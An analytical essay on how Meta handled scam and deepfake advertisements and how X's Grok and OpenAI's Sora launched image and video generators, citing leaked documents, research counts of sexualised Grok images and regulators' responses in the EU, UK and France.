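In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters began reporting on internal Meta documents about scam advertisements. The documents came from several parts of Meta, including its finance, legal and safety teams. Engen Tham joined him for an investigation of advertisers in China. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the articles. The table lists the main claims beside replies from Meta spokesman Andy Stone.

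| From the documents | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of 2024 revenue, or $16 billion | The estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" and counted many legitimate advertisements; Meta gave no new figure |
| Meta bans an advertiser only when its systems are at least 95% certain of fraud | None reported on the threshold itself |
| Suspected scammers below the threshold pay more to advertise | This makes them less competitive; tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue |
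| In early 2025, one enforcement team could not cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue | The figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit |
| Leaders chose to act only when regulators were about to | This is not company policy |
| Layoffs in 2023 removed everyone handling advertisers' brand-rights complaints | Meta has since substantially expanded its staff working on scam advertising |

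Stone also said the documents gave a selective view. That objection deserves some weight, because a leaked memo may record one manager's opinion or a plan the company later dropped. But Meta disputed what many of the figures meant, not whether the documents were real.

### How much of the money comes from deepfakes

The $16 billion includes revenue from advertisements for illegal casinos, sexual services and banned medical products, most of which have nothing to do with synthetic content. A narrower estimate, about $7 billion a year, covers advertisements with clear signs of fraud. Another document lists $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with a higher legal risk, such as those falsely claiming to represent a brand or public figure. Even this category can include scams without deepfakes, because a scammer can impersonate a celebrity with an ordinary photograph.

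Reuters gave no estimate for synthetic impersonation alone, but it reported that Japanese regulators complained in 2024 about fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. FOX 13 Seattle's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* describes a lawsuit alleging that many of the scam advertisements use AI video. Deepfakes are clearly part of the problem, but nobody outside Meta can say how large a part.

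Meta's commercial interests have sometimes favoured stricter treatment of impersonation. In 2022, when the company classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem, it told staff to concentrate on scammers posing as celebrities and major brands. These scams could reduce revenue by upsetting advertisers and public figures, according to one document.

### What a 95% threshold allows

Suppose Meta's system estimates a 90% chance of fraud for each of 1,000 advertisers. All 1,000 stay because none reaches the 95% threshold for removal. If the estimates are accurate, about 900 of the advertisers are fraudulent and 100 are honest.

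Lowering the threshold to 90% would remove the 900 fraudulent advertisers but also ban the 100 honest ones, some of whom may depend on Facebook for most of their customers. Lowering it further would ban more honest advertisers. The next table uses four hypothetical groups of 1,000 advertisers each, with scores of 97%, 90%, 70% and 50%.

| Ban at or above | Frauds banned | Honest advertisers banned | Frauds left |
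|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 970 | 30 | 2,100 |
| 90% | 1,870 | 130 | 1,200 |
| 70% | 2,570 | 430 | 500 |
| 50% | 3,070 | 930 | 0 |

Moving from 95% to 90% catches nine more frauds for every additional honest advertiser banned. Moving from 70% to 50% catches only one.

The best threshold for banning an advertiser depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let p be the probability of fraud, F the harm from leaving a fraud in place, and H the harm from banning an honest advertiser. A ban does more good than harm when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × H. At p = 0.95, the two sides are equal when H is 19 times F, so a 95% threshold suits the public only if banning an honest advertiser is about 19 times as bad as leaving a fraud in place. That ratio might be right for a seller who exaggerates what a face cream can do, but it is hard to believe for someone who steals people's savings.

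All of this assumes that the scores are accurate. If only 60% of 1,000 advertisers scored at 90% were frauds, a 90% threshold would ban 400 honest advertisers from that group instead of the expected 100. Meta could check the scores' accuracy by investigating a random sample of advertisers at each score.

Meta could also check a suspected advertiser's identity before deciding on a ban. A company that verifies advertisers for Google told Meta that checks would cost at least $20 each, so checking all 1,000 would cost at least $20,000. Most of the honest 100 should pass. Some frauds would pass too, since consultants hired by Meta found that scammers in China used AI to forge documents. Stone said Meta rejected the verification company because its process took too long, not because of the cost.

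Advertisers had other protections besides the threshold. According to the documents, Meta blocked a small advertiser only after it had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" collected more than 500 strikes without losing access. Letting large customers break the rules hundreds of times is hard to explain without considering how much they spend, even if knowing them better could justify a higher standard of proof.

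### Charging suspected scammers more

Advertisers compete for space in an automated auction, and Meta makes suspected scammers bid more to win. Suppose a shop bids $5 and a suspected scammer bids $8. If Meta counts only half of the scammer's bid, he has to offer more than $10 to win. The shop's advertisement appears unless he raises his bid that far, in which case Meta earns more from him than it would have without the penalty.

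Stone's statement that overall revenue fell slightly is evidence against the suspicion that Meta designed the penalty to make money. But a higher price is least likely to deter the most lucrative frauds, because someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars can afford it. Reuters reported that Meta found that more than half of one large Chinese advertiser's ads were deceptive and responded by charging it more. Meta said it later cut ties with the company.

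### The limit on lost revenue

Meta's revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $90 billion, so the 0.15% limit on revenue lost by blocking advertisements was about $135 million. That is roughly 4% of the $3.5 billion that the riskiest scam advertisements were thought to bring in every six months. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." The limit also counted revenue from legitimate advertisements that the team blocked by mistake.

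Another set of figures supports part of Stone's reply. Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a drop of 2.8 percentage points and almost 19 times the 0.15% limit. That would have been impossible if the limit had capped losses from all enforcement, unless honest advertisers took over most of the space. The limit probably applied to one team's actions, after allowing for replacement advertisements or for work done elsewhere. Even so, the manager used it to urge caution about enforcement, and it could have influenced decisions without being an absolute cap.

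In a case from May 2025, staff found that 800 accounts selling advertisements from China had brought in $28 million in a month from advertisements that broke Meta's rules. More than three-quarters of the spending came through accounts with special protection for Meta's partner agencies. When someone asked whether Meta would punish the partners, a colleague said no because "the revenue impact is too high." The enforcement team proposed closing accounts worth only $2.8 million a month, but first wanted to confirm that colleagues responsible for advertising growth wouldn't object. Stone said these numbers weren't final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

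If the report of that exchange is accurate, revenue changed what happened to particular advertisers. Outside tests almost never produce evidence of that quality.

### Who could stop the enforcers

In 2024, a specialist team cut the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned advertisements, from 19% to 9%. According to a document from late that year, the team was then "asked to pause" after a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive). Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025, the share had risen to about 16%.

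Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. Reuters couldn't establish exactly what Zuckerberg did. The sequence of events shows that the team had no protection from a decision to put revenue over safety. It doesn't prove that Zuckerberg made one, because a general order to fight scams could have led managers to move people off a successful project. According to one document, Meta lifted the freeze to "unlock" revenue.

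### When a law changed the calculation

Meta's staff also estimated that verifying every advertiser in the world would cost about $2 billion (C in the earlier formula) and reduce revenue by up to 4.8% (R), or about $7.9 billion in 2024. Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements, so L was far smaller than R + C if fines were the only loss it avoided. Another analysis put the possible cost of European and British rules making Meta liable for users' losses at $9.3 billion, which would have brought L close to R + C. These are upper estimates from separate documents, but they suggest why Meta fought new laws while declining to verify everyone voluntarily.

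Taiwan required platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened Meta with a $180,000 fine for each unverified scam advertisement. Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Meta's own tests in markets with such rules found that scam advertisements fell immediately by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reported a 94% fall in advertisements involving identity impersonation, but it had also introduced its own AI scanning and a reporting site. Meta's systems showed many of the blocked advertisements to people in other countries. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and worked best alongside other measures.

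The reported calculations don't include revenue from a generator. Google also owns generators and earns most of its money from advertising, yet it says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. An internal Meta review concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google. Owning a generator therefore can't by itself explain Meta's leniency, and advertising revenue is the better-supported explanation.

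### The Ronaldo deepfake

A rule can also fail because the wrong people have the power to apply it, as happened with a fake endorsement on Facebook. In September 2024, a user posted a video in which the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário seemed to recommend an app for Plinko, an online game, though the voice didn't match his lips. The video claimed that average players could earn more than teachers or bus drivers, and the link led to a different game.

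People viewed the post more than 600,000 times and reported it more than 50 times, according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling*. The user who brought the case had reported the video and then appealed, but no human reviewed either the report or the appeal. Meta removed the post only after the Board selected the case. In June 2025, the Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, overturned the company's original decision to leave the post up.

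Someone had also paid Meta to promote the post. Meta eventually disabled the ad for breaking its advertising rules, but this didn't trigger a review of the original post, which stayed online. Since Meta had already given up the payment, a gap between its two review systems explains this part of the failure better than a wish to keep the money.

Meta let only specialist teams, not its ordinary reviewers, remove posts for impersonating a famous person to commit fraud. It wanted to be sure the celebrity hadn't really endorsed the product, and it feared that reviewers in different regions would apply the rule inconsistently. The Oversight Board answered that some fakes are obvious, and that celebrities usually have other protection against mistaken removals. It recommended giving ordinary reviewers signs to look for, such as watermarks or speech out of sync with the lips.

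Relying on public reports, the Board concluded that Meta was probably leaving up a lot of scam content to avoid removing a few genuine endorsements. This is the same trade-off as the 95% threshold. The Board also searched Meta's public Ad Library for "Plinko app" and found more than 3,900 active results, several of which used similar AI-generated endorsements.

Such searches can make Meta's enforcement look better than it is. After learning that Japanese regulators used the Ad Library to look for scams, Meta's staff repeated the regulators' likely searches and deleted the scams they found. One stated aim was to make problem content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Reuters reported that Meta later used the method in other countries. Stone replied that the deleted advertisements also disappeared from Meta's platforms, so the work protected users, but it protected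 them best from scams an inspector was likely to find. Testers should vary their search terms and also collect advertisements from the feeds of volunteers.

### The European Commission's preliminary findings

On December 3, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had breached the Digital Services Act (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said that millions of scam advertisements had drawn billions of views in the EU, and that Meta hadn't sufficiently assessed tactics that scammers used repeatedly, including AI-generated or manipulated content in which public figures appear to have profited from an investment.

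Meta had identified the risk, but it remained largely unchanged over the first four annual risk assessments that the Act required of the company. The Commission also criticised Meta's measures against fake accounts and its tools for reporting scams. The remedies it suggested included advertiser verification, whose cost Meta's staff had estimated.

These findings are preliminary, and Meta can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover, or about $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue of more than $200 billion. A tenth of that would exceed the $1 billion in penalties that Meta once expected.

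ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million advertisements in the past year. KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users* includes the company's claim that it removed 92% of them before anyone reported them. That percentage leaves out the scams Meta missed. The risk could also have stayed the same despite real effort by Meta, if scammers were trying harder each year. The Commission's case is stronger where it names specific measures that Meta could have taken and didn't.

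### Meta's own advertising tools

Meta also sells advertisers tools for making synthetic content, called Advantage+ creative, which generate alternative pictures and text and then test which versions get the most response. Marketing Dive reported in 2025 that Meta's AI-powered advertising products, including Advantage+, were together bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $60 billion a year. That figure covers much more than generated images, so it isn't an estimate of G, the revenue at stake for the generator.

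The most direct evidence linking these tools to scams is an experiment by Horwitz. He created an advertisement asking people whether they wanted a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Advantage+ generated ten variants, some with AI-generated people, and recommended running them all. It also suggested text that promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system." Horwitz refused, partly because some of the claims were false, and published his own version, which reached more than 20,000 people.

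In its *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), the County of Santa Clara in California relies on this experiment to argue that Meta helps scammers create advertisements. No court has yet ruled on that allegation. The experiment shows that the tools would make a dubious offer more persuasive, but one reporter's test can't show how often real scammers use them. The tools did not imitate a real person in the test, and no public evidence connects them to the Ronaldo video or to other celebrity deepfakes.

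### Labels on AI-made advertisements

In 2024, Meta began labelling advertisements made with its own generative tools. In *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products*, Pavón (2025) explained that the label would appear beside the word "Sponsored" if the tools had added a photorealistic person. For other significant edits, the label could appear in a three-dot menu.

In June 2026, Meta extended the labels to advertisements made with other companies' tools. It recognises these advertisements from industry-standard signals in their files. The labels appear in a new "About this ad" section of the same menu. Meta says on its help page that a label will sometimes appear next to "Sponsored" as well, and that some advertisements made with its own tools still won't have one.

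This system will do little against deliberate fraud. Meta told the Oversight Board that it hadn't labelled the Ronaldo video because the file contained no industry-standard signals and the user hadn't disclosed using AI. A scammer can still avoid a label in the same way. Viewers suspicious enough to open the menu are the least likely to need the warning. The label also doesn't distinguish a fake endorsement from a shoe advertisement with a generated background.

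The older labels may be useful evidence, however. Before June 2026, an automatic AI label on an ordinary commercial advertisement meant the advertiser had used Meta's tools. Researchers who saved scam advertisements with their labels could count how many were made with those tools, although missing labels would make the count too low. Meta could give a better answer from its records of which banned advertisers had used its generators.

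## Examining launch decisions: Grok on X and OpenAI's Sora

A company decides to launch a generator before it has to decide anything about what users make with it. Launches also leave more public evidence than most enforcement. Each has a date, so outsiders can compare what the company knew beforehand with what it did afterwards. Five questions are worth asking:

1. Did the company assess the risks before the launch?
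2. Who could have delayed it, and did anyone try?
3. Which safeguards were working on the first day?
4. What did the company measure afterwards?
5. What made it change course?

If a company's managers track only how many users it has and how long they stay, a harmful feature will look like a success until someone outside the company complains.

Grok's image tool on X and OpenAI's Sora app are good cases to examine because in each case the same owner controlled the generator and the feed. Grok posted its pictures from its own account, and Sora's feed consisted of clips made with Sora, so neither owner had to search strangers' uploads for harmful content.

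### How the images spread on X

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and has owned X since 2025. It merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in early 2026. The trouble followed what AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) called the recent rollout of a feature that let people alter pictures by typing an instruction. In late December 2025, users began tagging Grok's account under women's photos and asking it to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Grok replied in public with the altered picture, often beneath the woman's own post.

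On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body added. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before these posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. That is a fourteenfold increase, to about 340 images a minute. Musk's posts probably caused some of the increase, but the feature was new and might have spread quickly without them.

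Tools for making fake nude pictures already existed. One of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, Mr. Deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. But people had to go looking for that site, whereas Grok worked inside a network where the women, their colleagues and their harassers already had accounts, which created a particular danger. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), told the reporters that earlier tools had neither Grok's distribution nor its integration into a large platform.

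### How many images were sexualised

CCDH, a non-profit that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH used AI to help classify them and counted 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that appeared to show children. Grok made about 4.6 million images in those 11 days. CCDH scaled up its counts to estimate that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

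Sampling error hardly affects the larger figure, whose 95% interval is about 2.97 to 3.03 million. The figure for children has a proportionally much wider interval, about 19,000 to 28,000, because it rests on only 101 images. Classification errors could matter more. If software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other images, it would add about 20 to the 101, so people need to check the images it flags in such a rare category.

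Two other groups made their own counts. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. AI Forensics, the non-profit that also studied labels on TikTok and Instagram, published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) on January 5, only days after the flood began.

| Group | Images examined | Result |
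|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% included people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| New York Times | 525,000 from January 1–7 | At least 41% were probably sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 20,000 from December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualised; 0.5% were sexualised images of children |

The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things. CCDH included men and children and treated underwear and swimwear as revealing clothing, so its total can include legal images. It can also include images of invented people or of users who requested pictures of themselves. The sample can't show how many images depicted a real person who hadn't consented.

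Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. That dispute makes the newspaper's lower count useful. Even by that count, an account belonging to the company had published about 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. X and xAI didn't respond to the reporters' request for comment.

### What the restrictions missed

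On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. This greatly reduced the number of images, and paying users are easier to identify if police become involved. But it also turned a tool that people were using for abuse into a benefit of subscribing. Even a 90% cut from the rate CCDH estimated would have left Grok making about 27,000 sexualised images a day.

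About a week later, X said that nobody could use Grok's account to make "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The company said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in other close-fitting clothes. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual content in private.

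Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports CCDH's finding that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample, or about 29 pictures, were still on X on January 15. These had all come from one account that the company ran itself, so X did not have to search billions of uploads for them, which might reasonably take a host weeks. It could have hidden every image the account had posted since late December while staff reviewed them.

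In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Instructions for getting around the restrictions were circulating openly. xAI can remove known deepfakes from its own website without predicting new workarounds, even though no generator can block every determined user.

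The same article reports that SpaceX, in a filing for its planned stock-market listing, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. The harmful images had already spread by the time the company's expected loss from them (L in the earlier formula) was large enough to tell investors about.

### What staff had warned about

The company had reason to expect the problem. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* (September 2025) described a flirtatious avatar that could undress and a "spicy" setting for images and video. In it, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, warned that a company without a hard line against unpleasant material would face "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

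Safety teams at X also repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to heise online's *Media report*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. The Post's sources said xAI's own team for preventing serious harm had two or three people for most of 2025, while competitors had several dozen. Herald Business later reported that the team had about six people at the end of the year and had since shrunk. Both figures could be right if xAI hired a few people late in 2025.

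A small safety team makes it less likely that anyone examined a new feature thoroughly, but it doesn't prove neglect, since other staff may also work on safety and definitions of the job vary. The accounts of repeated warnings suggest that somebody tried to slow the launch but lacked the authority.

Managers were instead paying attention to how much people used Grok. In The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, employees say Musk promoted a new metric in meeting after meeting, "user active seconds", which closely tracked how long people spent with Grok. The Independent reported that Grok was lagging behind ChatGPT in Apple's app charts and that Musk told engineers to emphasise sexual features. Common Sense Media (2026), which rates technology for families, criticised features that unlocked special clothing for users who kept coming back.

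By those measures, the launch went well. On January 6, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, said a four-day surge had brought the highest engagement in the site's history. Bier didn't mention the images, and other events may have contributed to the surge. Daily downloads of the Grok app from January 1 to 19 were 72% higher than in the same part of December, according to the data firm Sensor Tower.

Most of the evidence about xAI's internal decisions comes from unnamed current and former employees, some of whom left unhappy. This evidence is weaker than the Meta documents, which recorded the reasons for decisions and the amounts involved at the time. No published document shows anyone at xAI rejecting a safeguard because it would reduce use.

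### The French prosecutors' suspicion

French prosecutors have made a more serious allegation about motive. They had been investigating X since January 2025, at first over claims that it manipulated its recommendation algorithm. They later expanded the investigation to include Holocaust denial by Grok, suspected complicity in spreading child sexual abuse material, and the sexual deepfakes.

In March 2026, the Paris prosecutor's office told US authorities that someone may have deliberately provoked the deepfake controversy to inflate the value of X and xAI before the listing planned for June. CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) says the prosecutors based this suspicion partly on Musk's posts at the height of the controversy. According to Le Monde, they read several of the posts as encouraging people to make non-consensual images.

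The timing and the rise in downloads are consistent with the prosecutors' theory, but also with a simpler one, in which Musk didn't plan a scandal but promoted a feature because it was drawing attention and didn't care enough about the people in the pictures. A scandal was also a risky way to prepare for a listing, since it brought investigations, national bans on Grok and a legal risk that SpaceX had to disclose. Messages showing that somebody expected the outrage and welcomed its effect on the valuation would be better evidence for the prosecutors' theory.

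Musk called the February search of X's French offices a "political attack". The prosecutors summoned him to a voluntary interview on April 20. In *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity" in spreading child abuse materials*, Petrequin (2026) reported that the US Justice Department had written a letter in which it refused to help and accused France of trying to regulate an American business through prosecution. Musk welcomed the Wall Street Journal report that had revealed the letter.

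Musk didn't attend. On May 7, the prosecutor opened a judicial investigation, which puts judges in charge. The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation is a step in French procedure, not a finding of guilt.

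### Why Ofcom could investigate X but not the Grok app

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. It wanted to know whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, tried to prevent them and removed them quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

On February 3, Ofcom (2026) explained that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act covers search services, publishers of pornography, and sites where users share content with each other. A picture that Grok posts on X falls under the Act because other users can see it. If someone makes the same picture alone in the Grok app, the Act generally applies only if the picture is pornographic, and then it requires the service to check users' ages.

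This gap is a particular problem with a dual-role company, which can move a risky feature from its social network to its app, beyond the regulator's reach, and keep the customers. X's January restrictions left about the same gap, covering Grok's account on X but not its app or website. That doesn't show the company was trying to avoid Ofcom, since public images also caused most of the outcry. Other laws cover some of what the Act leaves out. The UK's data protection regulator opened a case about both X and xAI that includes how they developed Grok, and since February 6 it has been a crime in the UK to create or request an intimate image of someone without consent.

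Criminal laws of this kind also make outside testing harder. A researcher can upload a workshop scene to see whether YouTube labels it, but she can't lawfully ask a generator for an intimate picture of a stranger. Adult testers can use photos of themselves, but no volunteer's consent can make a sexual image of a child lawful. To learn whether a generator will produce such images of children, the public depends on bodies with legal permission to test or on images that other people have already made.

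Ofcom announced its own test on February 17. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, describes it as a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, in which researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. This resembles the outside tests in earlier sections, except that Ofcom can also order X to hand over records and compare them with what appeared on the test accounts. Ofcom planned to finish in March, but its October update included no results.

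In that update, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without age checks could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed this immediately, so Ofcom set aside the duties that specifically protect children from legal but harmful material, without making a finding on them. Child sexual abuse material remains part of the case because it is illegal. Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom hadn't said whether X broke the law over the images that prompted the investigation.

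### X's risk reports never mentioned Grok

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) explains that X must also produce a special risk report on Grok's functions. At the same time, the Commission extended an older investigation of X's recommendations to cover Grok's part in them. The case was still open in early December.

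X had already written three annual risk reports under the Act. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none mentioned or assessed Grok as a risk. One described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because X considered its controls adequate.

Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X had to assess. X could argue that Grok is a separate service from a separate company and belongs in another company's report. But the case for calling Grok a related system is strong for the version that posted the images, which had an account on X, took requests from X's users and published its answers there. It is less clear how much of Grok's separate website the reports should have covered.

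An annual report can also miss a feature that launches after it is published. That might excuse leaving out the editing tool, but not Grok itself, which X had offered since 2023. If a company can leave its own generator out of the assessment, the process will work worst for the product most likely to create a conflict of interest.

Vergnolle's full study is forthcoming. Her article overstates the evidence when it says Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. CCDH's figure was a central estimate of sexualised images that appeared to show children, and some of these might not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

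### The EU ban on nudification tools

The scandal also added to pressure for a new law. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned certain systems that make intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI 'nudifier' apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

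The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), forbids a company to offer a system in two situations. In the first, making such images is the system's purpose, as with an app that advertises undressing. The other covers general tools such as Grok. It applies when two conditions are both met:

- Anyone could foresee that the system would make such images, and users can get them repeatedly without significant technical changes.
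- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the images reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A company therefore has to keep up with the state of the art, plan for foreseeable workarounds and respond when a safeguard fails. It doesn't break the law just because one user gets past a filter. After January 2026, xAI could hardly call the misuse unforeseeable. A regulator would still need to show that xAI's current safeguards are inadequate, and repeated tests with the same kinds of request would be good evidence.

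A company could comply fully with the new ban and still produce much of what people objected to in January. For adults, the ban covers realistic images of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and its explanatory text excludes partly nude pictures that show neither. Many of the bikini pictures that CCDH counted would probably fall outside it. The woman in such a picture may still have a claim under privacy or data protection law, and X may still have to deal with the picture under the Digital Services Act.

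The law deals better with the division of responsibility that hampered Ofcom. It applies to the generator, whether or not anyone posts the result. The Commission also supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms, so one authority can examine Grok on X both as a generator and as part of a host.

Early enforcement will be difficult. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban began that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their services. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are the best answer when regulators haven't vigorously enforced the old ones. The delay in the Commission's case supports her view, although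 the older rules on platforms' risks wouldn't by themselves stop a small nudification app that hosts nothing.

### Sora's rules at launch

OpenAI launched the Sora app at the end of September 2025, alongside a new version of its video generator. The Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Meta's apps. OpenAI had the same commercial reasons as xAI to let people make whatever would spread.

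Sora launched with a consent rule. Before a living person could appear in other people's videos, they had to record a short clip of their face and voice, and they could choose who could use their likeness. Grok, by contrast, would alter a photo of almost anyone. OpenAI also put a visible watermark and provenance data on Sora's videos.

The rule didn't protect the dead, and users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr., Michael Jackson and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI required consent to use a living person's likeness, but it let users generate many well-known copyrighted characters unless the owner had told it to block them.

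OpenAI changed both rules within weeks. In early October, chief executive Sam Altman promised rights holders more control over their characters, closer to the opt-in rule for faces. Later that month, the company paused videos of King at his estate's request and agreed with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to strengthen protections for performers. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI acted on public figures only after an outcry from families and the union.

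OpenAI could have foreseen these complaints. The generator had to recognise a request for King to produce a convincing likeness of him, and a company that had written a consent rule for living people had evidently thought about impersonation. The gaps were also commercially useful, because famous people and characters draw attention to a new app. Still, the law on imitating dead people varies by jurisdiction, and a company might sincerely want to allow satire and history. OpenAI changed the rules quickly, which suggests that the original ones didn't rest on a strong principle.

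Powerful rights holders again got results that an ordinary person might not. But OpenAI had protected ordinary living people from the start, at least on paper, which is an important difference from Grok. The stricter copyright rule may even have been good for business, since a studio has little reason to sell a licence for characters that people can already generate without one. Disney agreed in December to bring its characters to Sora.

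### Why Sora closed

The data firm Appfigures estimated that Sora's monthly downloads fell by two-thirds, from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026. The October restrictions may have contributed by making the app less fun, but it is at least as likely that the novelty wore off. Downloads peaked after the restrictions, helped by the release of an Android version.

On March 24, OpenAI announced that it would close the app. In a short public message, it thanked users but gave no reason. Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision to leave video generation and "shift its priorities elsewhere". Press reports cited the cost of computing power and a plan to focus on coding tools and business customers.

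The closure is therefore poor evidence that safety concerns won, but better evidence of how G, the revenue a generator loses under a strict rule, can change. When a generator costs more to run than it brings in, its owner loses little by restricting it. OpenAI closed both the generator and the feed, so outsiders can't check whether enforcement became stricter. They could have checked if the feed had stayed open for clips from other companies' tools.

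Meta had launched a similar feed, Vibes, a few days before Sora. People make or remix AI videos in the Meta AI app and can share them to Instagram and Facebook. Labels matter more once a clip leaves Vibes, since everything in that feed is synthetic. Testers could make a realistic clip in Vibes, share it to Instagram and check whether it is still labeled. Lost metadata would hardly justify a missing label, because Meta controls every step of that route.

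### Profit, haste, ideology or incompetence

OpenAI also owned both the generator and the feed, but it launched Sora with better protections, so owning both can't fully explain what happened at X. Something else about the companies must account for the difference, such as who ran them or how much pressure they were under.

Haste could explain why safeguards were missing on the first day. This explanation fits Sora fairly well, since OpenAI fixed the most criticised rules within weeks, but it fits Grok less well. If the staff accounts are accurate, X's managers had heard the warnings well before the launch. Even a rushed company could have switched the feature off while it worked on a fix. X instead put the feature behind a paywall after eight days and left the app less restricted.

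Ideology is a more plausible explanation. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* relays a former employee's claim that Musk regarded safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Grok also produced Holocaust denial, and AI Forensics found illegal Nazi and Islamic State material among its images. Such content probably earned xAI little, so a general dislike of restrictions explains it better than a search for revenue. But ideology doesn't explain why paying customers kept a tool that other users lost.

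Incompetence may explain some details, such as a filter that recognised one kind of garment and missed others. With so few safety staff, xAI may have been unable to do better quickly. But management chose the size of the team, and a company doesn't need more experts to turn a feature off.

The evidence for a commercial motive is substantial but mostly circumstantial. Musk was pressing for more use, staff described sexual features as a way to get it, and X announced record engagement during the worst days. Herald Business reported that Grok relied heavily on adult content and that some engineers left because of it. Profit and ideology reinforced each other, because an owner who sees restrictions as censorship will readily believe that removing them is good for business. The available evidence isn't enough to separate their effects.

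It is harder to show that X favoured Grok over other companies' generators. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh argues that the site's problem with non-consensual AI images goes much further than Grok. The first example is a post offering to show people their neighbours without clothes. If X is equally lenient with promotions for outside undressing tools, protecting Grok can't be its only reason for being lenient. Marsh works for AlgorithmWatch, a research group that says X blocked its attempts to study the problem.

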